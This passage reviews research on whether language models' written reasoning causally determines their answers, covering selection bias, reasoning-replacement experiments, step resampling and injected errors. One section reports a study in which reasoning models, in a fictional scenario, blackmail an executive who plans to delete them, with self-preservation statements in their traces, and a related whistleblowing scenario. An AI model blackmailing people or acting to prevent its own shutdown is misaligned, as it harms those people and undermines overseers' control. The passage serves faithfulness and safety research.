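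This shows only that the ranking rule improves the final score, although they describe it as causal evidence. The rule selects among traces without changing them, so ranking by a feature that only accompanies correct answers would also improve the score. In the earlier invented case, a correct first line makes both a sound later line and a correct answer more likely. Choosing a trace with a sound later line would raise accuracy from 60% to 78%, even though that line has no effect on the answer.

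Hassid and colleagues propose running several attempts in parallel, stopping when the first few finish and taking a vote among them. This method, too, can save time and improve accuracy whether or not length itself affects accuracy. They also trained models on the shortest, longest or random traces for each question, and training on the shortest gave better results. This is an intervention on the training data, but the short traces may have differed from the long ones in more than length.

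In their second experiment, Feng and colleagues changed the text. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and cut each one off after an abandoned attempt. The model then continued each trace eight times with the attempt left in and eight times with it deleted. Deleting the last abandoned attempt raised accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for gpt-oss-120B. Deleting the first raised it by about 8 points in both models.

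This is much stronger evidence, because both versions had fresh continuations and only the text differed. But every trace had originally ended in a wrong answer, so harmful attempts were probably overrepresented. Deleting abandoned attempts from successful traces might help less, or even hurt.

### Correlations created by selection

Keeping only correct traces can make unrelated features look related. Suppose a model writes 400 traces for one question. It follows a good plan in half of them and, independently, checks its work in half, so each combination occurs in 100 traces.

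| Plan | Checks its work? | Traces | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 100 | 90 |
| Good | No | 100 | 80 |
| Poor | Yes | 100 | 60 |
| Poor | No | 100 | 10 |

Among the correct traces, 60% of those with checks have a good plan (90 of 150), compared with 89% of those without (80 of 90). In this filtered group, checking seems to go with poor planning. The answer is a collider because the plan and the checking both affect it, and selecting correct traces removes most of those with a poor plan and no checks.

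Keeping only the top-ranked traces can distort the relation between a feature and correctness. Suppose length and correctness are unrelated, with 100 traces in each of four groups: long and correct, long and wrong, short and correct, and short and wrong. A ranking system favours both short traces and correct answers. If it discards only the 100 long, wrong traces, every remaining long trace is correct, compared with half of the short ones. Length now appears to predict correctness, but only because of the filter. An analyst can avoid this by including the discarded traces in the analysis.

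Some exclusions distort a comparison less. Hassid and colleagues left out traces that hit the limit of 32,768 thinking tokens before reaching an answer. Counting these as wrong would probably have made long traces look even less accurate.

### Prediction and the choice of experiments

A confounded correlation can still help with prediction. Someone deciding which answers to double-check doesn't need to know whether longer traces cause errors or harder questions cause both. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested length as a warning sign in six reasoning models on ten datasets. On average, length separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the models' own statements of confidence did. Combining the two worked better than either alone in nearly all cases. They report that length remained a useful signal after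 they adjusted for difficulty.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well length and other signals separate correct answers from wrong ones. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MATH-500, the AUROC for length was between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models. It fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 on questions from other domains, more than for any other signal in the paper.

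The paper also disputes a claim by Devic and colleagues that length becomes informative only after training for reasoning. On its open-ended mathematics problems, where lengths vary widely, length was just as informative for models without such training. The relation between length and correctness can also differ between reasoning models, so a length cut-off that works for one may be useless for another. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), unusually long traces were a sign of failure in DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still correct on 84.4% of its longest tenth of traces, only a few points below its best.

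Observational studies can also suggest what to test experimentally, and checking is a good candidate. Feng and colleagues found that more review usually went with lower accuracy. Wang and Reid compared longer and shorter traces that followed the same plan, and found that the extra text contained more checking when the longer trace won than when it lost. These results could both be true if models check more after making mistakes and the checks then correct some of them. To test this, a researcher would have to add or remove the checks while leaving the earlier mistakes in place.

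## Replacing the whole reasoning text while the prompt stays fixed

An experimenter can replace all of the reasoning, rather than delete only an abandoned attempt, and keep the prompt fixed. Neither the question's difficulty nor the rest of the text can then confound the result. Bao and colleagues ran this experiment and its reverse, which changes the prompt and keeps the reasoning. They combined the results into a causal graph for each model on each task.

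### Two arrows, four graphs

Bao and colleagues treat the instruction, the reasoning and the answer as variables, and hold the question constant. The instruction covers the task description, any worked examples and the phrasing. They ran the models at temperature 0, so the models always chose the most likely next token.

The researchers replaced the reasoning with either a "golden" text, which was a correct worked solution supplied by four of the six datasets, or a corrupted version of the model's own reasoning. To corrupt it, they changed digits in mathematics problems and added negations to the last third of the statements in logic problems. The instruction usually asked the model to act as a mathematics teacher. To change it, they either had GPT-4 rewrite it for another role, such as a chef or a detective, or added a hint towards a wrong answer.

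The effect of a replacement text r is the change in accuracy, where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

ATE = E(A | Q, do(R = r)) − E(A | Q)

To decide whether a change was more than chance, Bao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. Suppose b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right. If the replacement made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to go either way. The test gives the probability, in that case, of a split at least as uneven as b to c. They drew an arrow when that probability was below 1%.

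| | Instruction does not affect the answer | Instruction affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning affects the answer | Causal chain | Full connection |
| Reasoning does not affect the answer | Isolation | Common cause |

They interpret a causal chain as real reasoning, a common cause as explaining an answer the model already favours, and full connection as a mixture of the two. In the isolation case, the answer comes directly from the question or from chance. The experiments test only what affects the answer, so the "common cause" label assumes, without testing it, that the instruction also shaped the reasoning.

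### Word problems and addition

GPT-3.5-Turbo showed all the patterns except isolation. The tasks were six-digit addition, three-digit multiplication, school word problems (GSM8K) and three sets of logic questions. An asterisk marks a significant change from the model's accuracy with its own reasoning.

| Task | Own reasoning | Golden text | Corrupted text | Rewritten instruction | Misleading hint | Graph |
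|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 53.2%* | 22.8%* | Common cause |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 63.8%* | 0.0%* | 48.8% | 41.2% | Full connection |
| GSM8K | 74.2% | 100%* | 1.8%* | 74.2% | 74.6% | Causal chain |
| ProofWriter | 52.0% | 77.7%* | 42.7%* | 51.7% | 50.3%* | Full connection |
| FOLIO | 58.8% | – | 49.5%* | 57.8% | 56.3% | Causal chain |
| LogiQA | 48.0% | – | 44.0%* | 47.3% | 43.3%* | Full connection |

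On the word problems, the model's accuracy followed the text almost completely. On addition, correct and corrupted steps gave nearly the same accuracy, while a misleading hint cut it to 22.8% with the steps unchanged. (Multiplication counts as full connection because a hint also lowered accuracy significantly when the model had the golden steps.)

The addition result fits the transcripts described earlier in which right totals followed wrong steps. Among GPT-4's transcripts with wrong steps, 99.7% still ended in the right total. In multiplication, by contrast, 44% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's transcripts had right steps but a wrong answer, because the model failed to collect the partial products or add them up. Bao and colleagues count both kinds of mismatch as consistency errors, but failing to finish a calculation is not evidence that the model had settled its answer in advance.

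The reasoning may still have affected addition. GPT-3.5-Turbo got about 77% of the sums right with written steps, whether those steps were correct or corrupted, but 96.2% when it gave only the totals. Something about the step-by-step format seems to have lowered accuracy, even though the digits in the steps hardly mattered. The two prompts also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

Reinserting the text may itself have had an effect. In the control condition, the model received the steps it had written and scored 78.2% on addition, compared with its usual 67.4%. The identity for a fixed prompt implies that these figures should agree if the input and settings are identical, so the format probably changed. Bao and colleagues were right to compare the altered texts with the control condition, since both involve inserted text.

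They repeated the tests on GPT-4 and on the 7B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Across the 24 model-task pairs, they found ten full connections, five common causes, five cases of isolation and four causal chains. One of the arrows is there because correct column sums unexpectedly lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on addition from 45.8% to 33.2%.

### Separating the thinking from the explanation

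In *Correlation or Causation*, Bao and co-authors test a reasoning model's thinking and its explanation separately, corrupting one while holding the other and the instruction constant. They count a significant effect from either as a causal arrow from reasoning to answer. They dropped the golden text and the rewritten instructions, so all the remaining changes are meant to lower accuracy.

They also introduced a relative effect:

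relative effect = fall in accuracy ÷ accuracy before the change

A fall in accuracy from 90% to zero and a fall from 70% to zero are both relative effects of 100%, which makes models with different starting accuracies easier to compare. The researchers count any rise in accuracy as an effect of zero.

They found causal chains in 30% of model–task pairs for five ordinary models and in 63% for five reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, each had a causal chain on five of the six tasks (83%). Three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its written output) each had one on three of the six tasks (50%).

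The averages are for rather different groups. Four of the five ordinary models date from 2023 and were tested on GSM8K, while the reasoning models were tested on the harder MATH-500. A fairer comparison is between three 32B models built on the same Qwen base. The ordinary instruction-tuned model and the distilled model each had causal chains on three tasks, and QwQ-32B had them on five. The researchers conclude that the training method matters more than the presence of a thinking stage, which is plausible, but here the conclusion depends on a difference of two tasks.

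In DeepSeek-R1, corrupting the explanation cut accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8% on addition and from 80.7% to 74.0% on LogiQA. Corrupting the thinking while holding the explanation constant never had a relative effect above 1.9%. The thinking could still affect the answer by shaping the explanation, which this test doesn't measure. Once the explanation is finished, a model may make little use of the text before it.

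### Training on answers that a program can check

The researchers next tested how training affects the graphs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small ordinary model, by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model attempts mathematics problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. After 2,000 training steps, the number of tasks with a causal chain had risen from one to four, and average accuracy from 59% to 62%. The relative effects show where the new chains came from:

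| Task | Corrupted reasoning, before → after | Misleading hint, before → after | Graph, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% | Full connection → full connection |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% | Full connection → full connection |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% | Full connection → causal chain |
| ProofWriter | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% | Full connection → causal chain |
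| FOLIO | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% | Causal chain → causal chain |
| LogiQA | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% | Full connection → causal chain |
| Average | 61.2% → 58.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% | One causal chain → four |

All three new causal chains appeared because the hint lost its significant effect. On LogiQA, a drop of 1.2 points in the hint's effect was enough to change the graph. The average effect of the reasoning fell slightly. Training made this model harder to mislead on four tasks and easier to mislead on the two arithmetic ones, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that training made answers depend more on the reasoning.

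The base version of the model changed less steadily, with no causal chains at the start, one after 600 training steps, none after 1,000 and two after 2,000.

To investigate why the graphs changed, the researchers added irrelevant numbers to the MATH-500 questions, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a problem that uses neither letter, and measured how much accuracy fell. In the instruction-tuned model, the relative drop shrank from 39% to about 17% during training. Across both models, checkpoints (saved versions) with more causal chains tended to have smaller drops (correlation −0.68, p = 0.065).

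That p-value corresponds to eight data points. Since the researchers measured every change from the start of training, two of the eight must be the starting checkpoints, where both changes are zero by definition. The other six come from only two training runs. Training time could also be a common cause of the two trends.

In a separate comparison, they trained the same 3B base model on the same mathematics data by distillation or by reinforcement learning. The distilled model did better on the original questions but worse on those with irrelevant numbers. This is good evidence about distraction, but weaker evidence about whether the written reasoning determines the answer, because the irrelevant numbers change the question, which can affect the answer either through the reasoning or directly.

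Bao and colleagues had earlier reported that other kinds of training weaken the reasoning's influence. Replacing the reasoning in Mistral-7B changed accuracy by an average of 20.4 points for the base model, 17.9 after training on example responses and 13.8 after further training on human preferences. Adding two worked examples to GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt raised the average change from 20.8 to 25.1 points.

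*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) edits single steps and reports a different pattern in the newer Qwen3 family. From 4B parameters upward, base models and their further-trained versions differed by at most 0.03 in how often their answers followed a wrong step, and larger models followed the steps more. Bao and colleagues had concluded that size alone does not strengthen the causal structure, but the models they compared also differed in training, and their analysis included the instruction's influence. The Qwen3 result covers only how much answers depend on the text. That dependence also changed little on average when the 3B model learned from verifiable rewards.

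### When a small change becomes a missing arrow

The graphs omit an arrow when an effect is not statistically significant, but significance depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the effect. For example, the 1.8% drop in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on addition caused by a misleading hint counted as an arrow, but the 7.1% drop in GPT-4's accuracy on FOLIO caused by corrupted reasoning did not.

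With corrupted reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 got nine fewer of 500 sums right. If nine answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a split that uneven would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. GPT-4 got ten fewer of 204 FOLIO questions right, but its result was not significant. Ten changes in one direction and none in the other would have been significant, so some wrong answers must have become right. At least twelve answers must have gone from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. GPT-4's answers therefore changed between right and wrong on at least 14 of the 204 questions, nearly 7%, when its reasoning was corrupted, yet the graph shows no effect.

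If a model always picks the most likely token, even one changed answer would show that the reasoning text affects the answer to that question. Hosted models' answers can vary a little even at temperature 0, so some of the 14 changes may be noise. The researchers could measure that noise by running the same text twice.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another. Llama-2-7B got one of its 500 multiplications right, so corrupted text could hardly lower its accuracy, even if it changed many answers. Bao and colleagues classify this pair of model and task as isolation. Their other four cases of isolation were all on FOLIO or LogiQA, the datasets without golden text, where fewer tests could detect a causal arrow.

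The relative effect is unstable when accuracy is low. In the Mistral-7B experiments, a hint had a relative effect of 100% on the base model's addition because the model answered one sum correctly before the hint and none after it. That 100% has a sixth of the weight in the reported average of 36.9% for the instruction's influence. Without addition, the average would be 24.3%.

Recording increases in accuracy as zero can also remove a causal arrow. With two worked examples in the prompt, corrupting the reasoning steps significantly raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on addition, by 6.2 points. The first study counts this increase as an effect of the reasoning, while the second records it as zero.

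### One experiment, two graphs

The first study classifies GPT-4 on GSM8K as a causal chain, while the second uses the same data and classifies it as isolation. Golden text had raised accuracy significantly, from 94.8% to 100%, and corrupted text had lowered it by 1.6 points, which was not significant. The second study drops the golden-text test, so its causal graph has no arrow from reasoning to answer.

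The same omission explains every other difference between the two classifications. Seven of the 24 shared pairs have a different graph in the second study, and removing the golden-text results from the first study's tables reproduces all seven. In some cases, the graph loses the arrow from the instruction. GPT-4 on ProofWriter went from full connection to causal chain because the hint had mattered only when the model had the golden text. Over the 24 pairs, full connections fell from ten to four, causal chains rose from four to six, and isolation rose from five to eight.

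By this reasoning there should be an eighth difference. A hint lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's multiplication accuracy by 4.2 points. The first study's table does not mark this drop as significant, but the second study reports it as significant, so the pair remains a full connection.

In these studies, the label "causal chain" means that the specific changes tested in the reasoning had a detectable effect and the specific changes tested in the instruction did not. The effect sizes are more informative than the labels, so they are a better basis for comparing the two studies.

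### Copying an answer, repairing an error

Even a large effect doesn't show how the model used the text. A worked GSM8K solution usually ends by calculating the number the question asks for. A model that only copied the last number would score 100% with golden text and close to zero with the digits changed, much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Addition steps give only single column sums, so there is no finished total to copy. This difference may explain some of the contrast between the two tasks.

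*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) presents evidence for copying in open models of 3B to 32B parameters. Removing only the final answer statement from GSM8K solutions made a 3B model almost 20 times less sensitive to errors near the end. The paper interprets this to mean that models may compute through the steps while writing them, but mostly follow an explicitly stated result when they answer. It limits the claim to reasoning that ends in an answer line.

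The multiplication results are better evidence that a model calculates from the text, because copying a finished answer can't easily explain them. The model still has to add up the partial products, which is why golden steps raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy only to 63.8%. Corrupting the steps cut its accuracy to zero, and cut GPT-4's from 85.8% to 4.0%.

Unchanged accuracy is ambiguous too, since the model may have ignored the text or noticed the error and repaired it. Bao and colleagues saw something like repair while choosing how to corrupt the reasoning. When they swapped names or reordered the steps of a logic problem, the model usually started a new line of reasoning. Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle made no significant difference, so they negated those at the end. The measured effects therefore apply to changes they selected because the model would follow them.

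GPT-4 may have repaired the corrupted reasoning on the word problems. Golden text corrected all 26 of its wrong answers, so it evidently could use the text, yet changing the digits throughout its own reasoning reduced its correct answers by only eight overall. A model that recalculates instead of using a bad step has responded to the text, even though its accuracy stays the same. Researchers would have to examine what the model writes after the inserted text to tell whether it corrected the text or ignored it.

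*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* separates whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what follows. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions. A row of dots changed about 4% of its answers, while an argument for a different answer changed about 96%. The model could usually answer without the reasoning, but it followed a wrong argument when given one. The measured effect of the reasoning therefore depends on what text replaces it.

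### Changing the question as well

Both graph studies hold the question constant, so their graphs leave out its influence on the answer. A causal chain shows that rewording the instruction or adding a hint made no detectable difference, but the question may still affect the answer directly. GPT-3.5-Turbo was classified as a causal chain on GSM8K, yet it got 30% of those problems right without writing any reasoning. *Correlation or Causation* interprets isolation as a sign of memorised answers, but it is weak evidence of that because a model could equally work out a new answer from the question inside the network.

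Wang and colleagues tested the direct path by keeping the reasoning and replacing the question, using three models of 7B or 8B parameters and four sets of questions. This changed between 10% and 43% of the answers, depending on the model and task, while replacing the reasoning instead changed between 61% and 98%. By these measures, the question and the reasoning both directly affected the answer for every model and task, although the percentages depend on how different the replacements were. A new question also no longer matches the old reasoning, and a model may respond to that mismatch by behaving differently than it normally would.

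They then tried to remove the direct path by blocking the network's attention from the answer to the question, while leaving any answer options visible. With this change alone, replacing the question altered 1.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to easy science questions, down from 35.8%, and accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.4%. On a harder set, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.4%. Combining the block with special training didn't reduce the direct effect on every task. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the share of the same model's answers that changed with the question rose from 38.2% to 48.0%. For such tasks, the block left the statement being judged visible, because the model can't label a statement true or false without access to it.

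The block also leaves intact the network's internal states at the positions of the reasoning text, which the network computed while it still had access to the question. Wang and colleagues count information carried by these states as passing through the reasoning, though some of it may not appear in the words.

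## Changing or resampling single steps

Replacing the whole reasoning text can show that an answer depends on it, but not which part matters. To find out, researchers change one step at a time, usually a sentence. The surrounding text makes this harder than replacing everything.

Earlier text can confound a step's apparent effect on the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether to interview job applicants. When its reasoning contained a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time. The sentence had almost no effect, because the reasoning before it had already led to a rejection. If sᵢ is the step and A is the answer, the back-door path is sᵢ ← earlier steps → A.

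Later text mediates a step's effect on the answer (sᵢ → later steps → A). For example, a plan in the third sentence affects the answer mostly through the calculations that follow from it. Deleting the plan but keeping the calculations measures only the plan's direct effect. Letting the model rewrite everything after the deletion measures the total effect, but the model may restate the plan two sentences later, and the answer would then stay the same even if the plan was essential.

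Holding the question and the earlier steps fixed closes the back-door path, because they then act as a single prompt. The experimenter still has to decide what to do with the later text.

### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran four early tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They used eight multiple-choice datasets and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question, which averaged four sentences each.

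| Test | What the experimenters set | What the model writes afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The opening sentences, with nothing after them | Only the answer |
| Added mistake | The original text up to one step, then a wrong version of that step | The remaining reasoning and the answer |
| Paraphrase | A reworded opening | The remaining reasoning and the answer |
| Filler | Dots in place of all the reasoning | Only the answer |

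Of the four interventions, only adding a mistake changes a single step and lets the later steps change in response. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The results varied widely between datasets. On algebra word problems (AQuA), the complete reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Adding mistakes produced the same ranking of datasets, except that two traded places. Strong dependence on the reasoning didn't always come with a large gain in accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, showed the second-strongest dependence after AQuA, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only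 one percentage point.

Paraphrasing left accuracy nearly unchanged on almost all the datasets, so the exact wording probably mattered little. Filler didn't raise accuracy, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains from reasoning in this model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a later version of the filler test that has only a single "...", because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

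### Agreement with and without reasoning

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which took less compute than their other tests. They took high agreement as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model, and they concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

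But an accurate model will give mostly the same answers with and without reasoning, whether or not the reasoning affects them. The largest model scored 96% on the easiest science questions both with and without reasoning, so its two sets of answers had to match at least 92% of the time.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found that weak models often choose the same letter regardless of the question, which also produces agreement. They corrected for this by dividing the agreement rate by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The scores of weak models fell, and the corrected measure tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, up from 0.025), so they doubt that it is a valid measure of faithfulness.

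Some of that correlation comes from the correction itself. A model that always finds the right option among four will choose the same letter after about a quarter of random shuffles, so the division multiplies its score by about four, while the score of a model that always chooses A doesn't increase. The objection to the original measure doesn't depend on this correction, because a model could calculate 7.2% from its written steps in one run and directly from the question in another, and the two answers would still agree.

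Accuracy also complicates comparisons with human judgement. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) checked automatic measures against human labels of unfaithful reasoning. Whether the answer was wrong predicted these labels (AUROC 0.696) at least as well as any purpose-built metric, because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers. Only a language model acting as judge did better (0.782). Among wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance. The human annotators therefore found unfaithful reasoning mostly where the answer was wrong, whereas the agreement measure attributes it to models that answer correctly.

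### Drawing the continuation again

Truncation has another weakness, which Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, set out to avoid. If a model always writes a necessary step late in its reasoning, every answer forced before that step will be wrong, and the earlier sentences that led to it will seem to have no effect. They let the model finish its reasoning instead. For each sentence, they:

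1. Keep the question and all the text before the sentence.
2. Let the model continue 100 times from there, writing a new sentence, the rest of the reasoning and an answer.
3. Let it continue another 100 times with the original sentence in place.
4. Discard continuations from step 2 in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
5. Compare the two distributions of answers.

Without the fourth step, the procedure would often compare a sentence with a paraphrase of itself. Suppose accuracy is 60% with a sentence and 30% with a real alternative, but the model restates the same idea in 80% of its attempts. Accuracy over all the attempts is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, so a 30-point effect looks like a 6-point one. A separate model measures similarity by turning each sentence into a vector. Estimates become noisy when discarding leaves fewer than about ten real alternatives.

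Bogdan and colleagues measure the difference between the distributions as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σₐ P(a | replaced) × log [P(a | replaced) / P(a | kept)]

This is zero when the distributions are identical. In the example above, if only two answers occur, it is about 0.18 with natural logarithms. It measures how much the distribution changes but not whether the sentence helped.

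They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one wrong trace for each problem. The 20 traces had 144 sentences on average, so covering every sentence takes nearly 290,000 continuations. (The continuations that keep one sentence also serve as the replacements for the next.)

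Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking, had larger effects than calculations or recalled facts. A smaller distilled model showed the same pattern. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence made calculations look most important instead. The results are compatible because a calculation can supply the answer even though the model, once it had the plan, would almost always have done that calculation.

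In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not show the rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

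The same continuations can show how an effect passes through later text. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, a sentence with a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the probability that a later sentence would begin that count. Stating a total of 187 lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22.

Resampling estimates total effects. To estimate direct effects between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed and blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time. The two measures were only modestly correlated (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). They should differ because resampling includes indirect effects, but blocking attention also puts the network in an unusual state.

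### When removed content returns

Resampling one sentence doesn't stop the same idea from appearing later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample the text wherever the idea reappears, and count the rounds needed until it no longer appears. They call this count the sentence's resilience.

They tested it on four open reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a company's AI assistant reads in the company's emails that an executive plans to delete the assistant and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer rounds than any other kind of sentence took.

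They then compared answers when the idea was absent from all the later text. Removing self-preservation changed the answers very little (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), while removing plans changed them more. Under the simpler measure, which allows removed ideas to return, all kinds of sentence had seemed roughly equally important.

The result for plans should be interpreted with care because the formula selects continuations by what appears after the step, and the step affects that text. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the plan to be missing. Redrawing each time the idea returns reduces this problem compared with discarding whole continuations, but it still measures the effect of barring an idea throughout, which is a larger intervention than removing one sentence.

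The small effect of self-preservation statements doesn't rule out self-preservation as an influence on the decision. Every continuation still had the emails about the deletion in its prompt, and these could influence the decision even if the reasoning never mentioned survival. Macar and colleagues suggest that such statements are rationalisations, but they don't treat the small effect as definitive evidence on whether self-preservation plays a part.

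### Hand-written and resampled sentences

In resampling, the model being studied writes the replacement step, so the intervention is on-policy. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes written by a different model, and these may be off-policy, meaning the studied model would not plausibly write them at that point.

Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches in the blackmail scenario and a similar whistleblowing scenario. They inserted sentences that did things such as express doubt, raise ethical concerns or suggest alternatives. Some were hand-written, and others came from different models or from the same model in another context. For the on-policy version, they sampled sentences from the model at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning.

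| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no immediate effect | Blackmail: plan changes | Whistleblowing: no immediate effect | Whistleblowing: plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Hand-written | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. Models ignored off-policy sentences more often. In one trace, the inserted sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" followed a remark about who could start the deletion, and the model ignored it and went on to discuss his keycard.

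The contrast in final outcomes was much greater. Off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while some on-policy sentences eliminated the behaviour. Since plans changed at fairly similar rates in the blackmail scenario, much of this difference probably arose later, perhaps because models returned to their original plan after an off-policy sentence. The sentences could also have differed in content. A doubt the model raises itself may be more specific than a general expression of uncertainty, even if both count as doubt.

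These results show that hand-written edits can underestimate the influence of reasoning. Outside text can still have a large effect, since nearly all the answers changed when Wang and colleagues replaced the whole reasoning with wrong arguments.

### Injected errors and task difficulty

The experiments in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also insert text from outside the model's own reasoning, but on questions that have correct answers. The experimenters start with reasoning that led to the right answer and alter one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They delete everything after that step and let the model continue. The altered step may contain, for example, a wrong number or a confident claim that a wrong option is correct.

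The table shows how often the continuation ended in a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets. MMLU consists of exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

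For Gemma and Llama, errors carried through more often on datasets where the model was less accurate. The same held across subjects within MMLU, where every question has four options. Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since reasoning had the most influence on AQuA, where their model scored only 28% without it.

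Factors other than difficulty also affect how often a model follows the errors. The distilled DeepSeek model had low accuracy but rarely followed them, perhaps because it learned to check its work during training. The experimenters also filtered its traces for length, so its three datasets are hard to compare with each other.

The kind of error can also matter. Wrong numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Errors expressed in words did so in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases, respectively. Difficulty accounted for nearly all the explained variation across the whole experiment, but wrong numbers had far more influence than errors in words on the hard arithmetic, probably because later calculations used those numbers.

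These rates measure the effect of the injected errors only if the model would have stayed correct after the original step. That is certain when the model always picks the most likely token, but with random sampling some continuations would fail anyway, more often on hard questions. The automatic scoring also had errors. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human annotators found that 24% of the injected errors had carried through, compared with 44% in the paper's labels. The order of the three datasets remained the same.

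When the final answer stayed correct, it was difficult to tell whether the model had ignored the error or corrected it. An automatic judge classified between 4.0% and 89.2% of these cases as ignored errors, depending on its instructions. Human annotators agreed with each other much better and classified many supposed corrections as ignored errors.

Early errors carried through more often than later ones (33.5% for errors a quarter of the way into the reasoning, 22.5% at three quarters). More steps can build on an early error. But the number of remaining steps also depends on the length of the reasoning, which varies with difficulty, so comparing chains by remaining steps alone makes difficulty a confounder again.

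*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the earlier steps fixed and injects an error into what follows, but it measures how often a language model judge chooses the original continuation over the altered one. In one geometry problem, the original correctly finds a side of length √51, while the altered version uses the wrong ratio and gets 10. The more often the judge chooses the original, the higher the reasoning scores. Because both continuations share the same opening and a similar style, the judge's bias toward familiar text has less influence on the score.

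Sun and colleagues call this preference an average causal effect. It may help in choosing between traces, but it estimates how the injected error affects the judge, not how the step affects the answer. The step scores from Fu and colleagues have the same limitation because they also rely on a model's ratings.

### What the effect of a step refers to

A step's effect depends on the text before it. A sentence that changes the answer early in a trace may have no effect later, once almost every continuation gives the same answer. Bogdan and colleagues excluded sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

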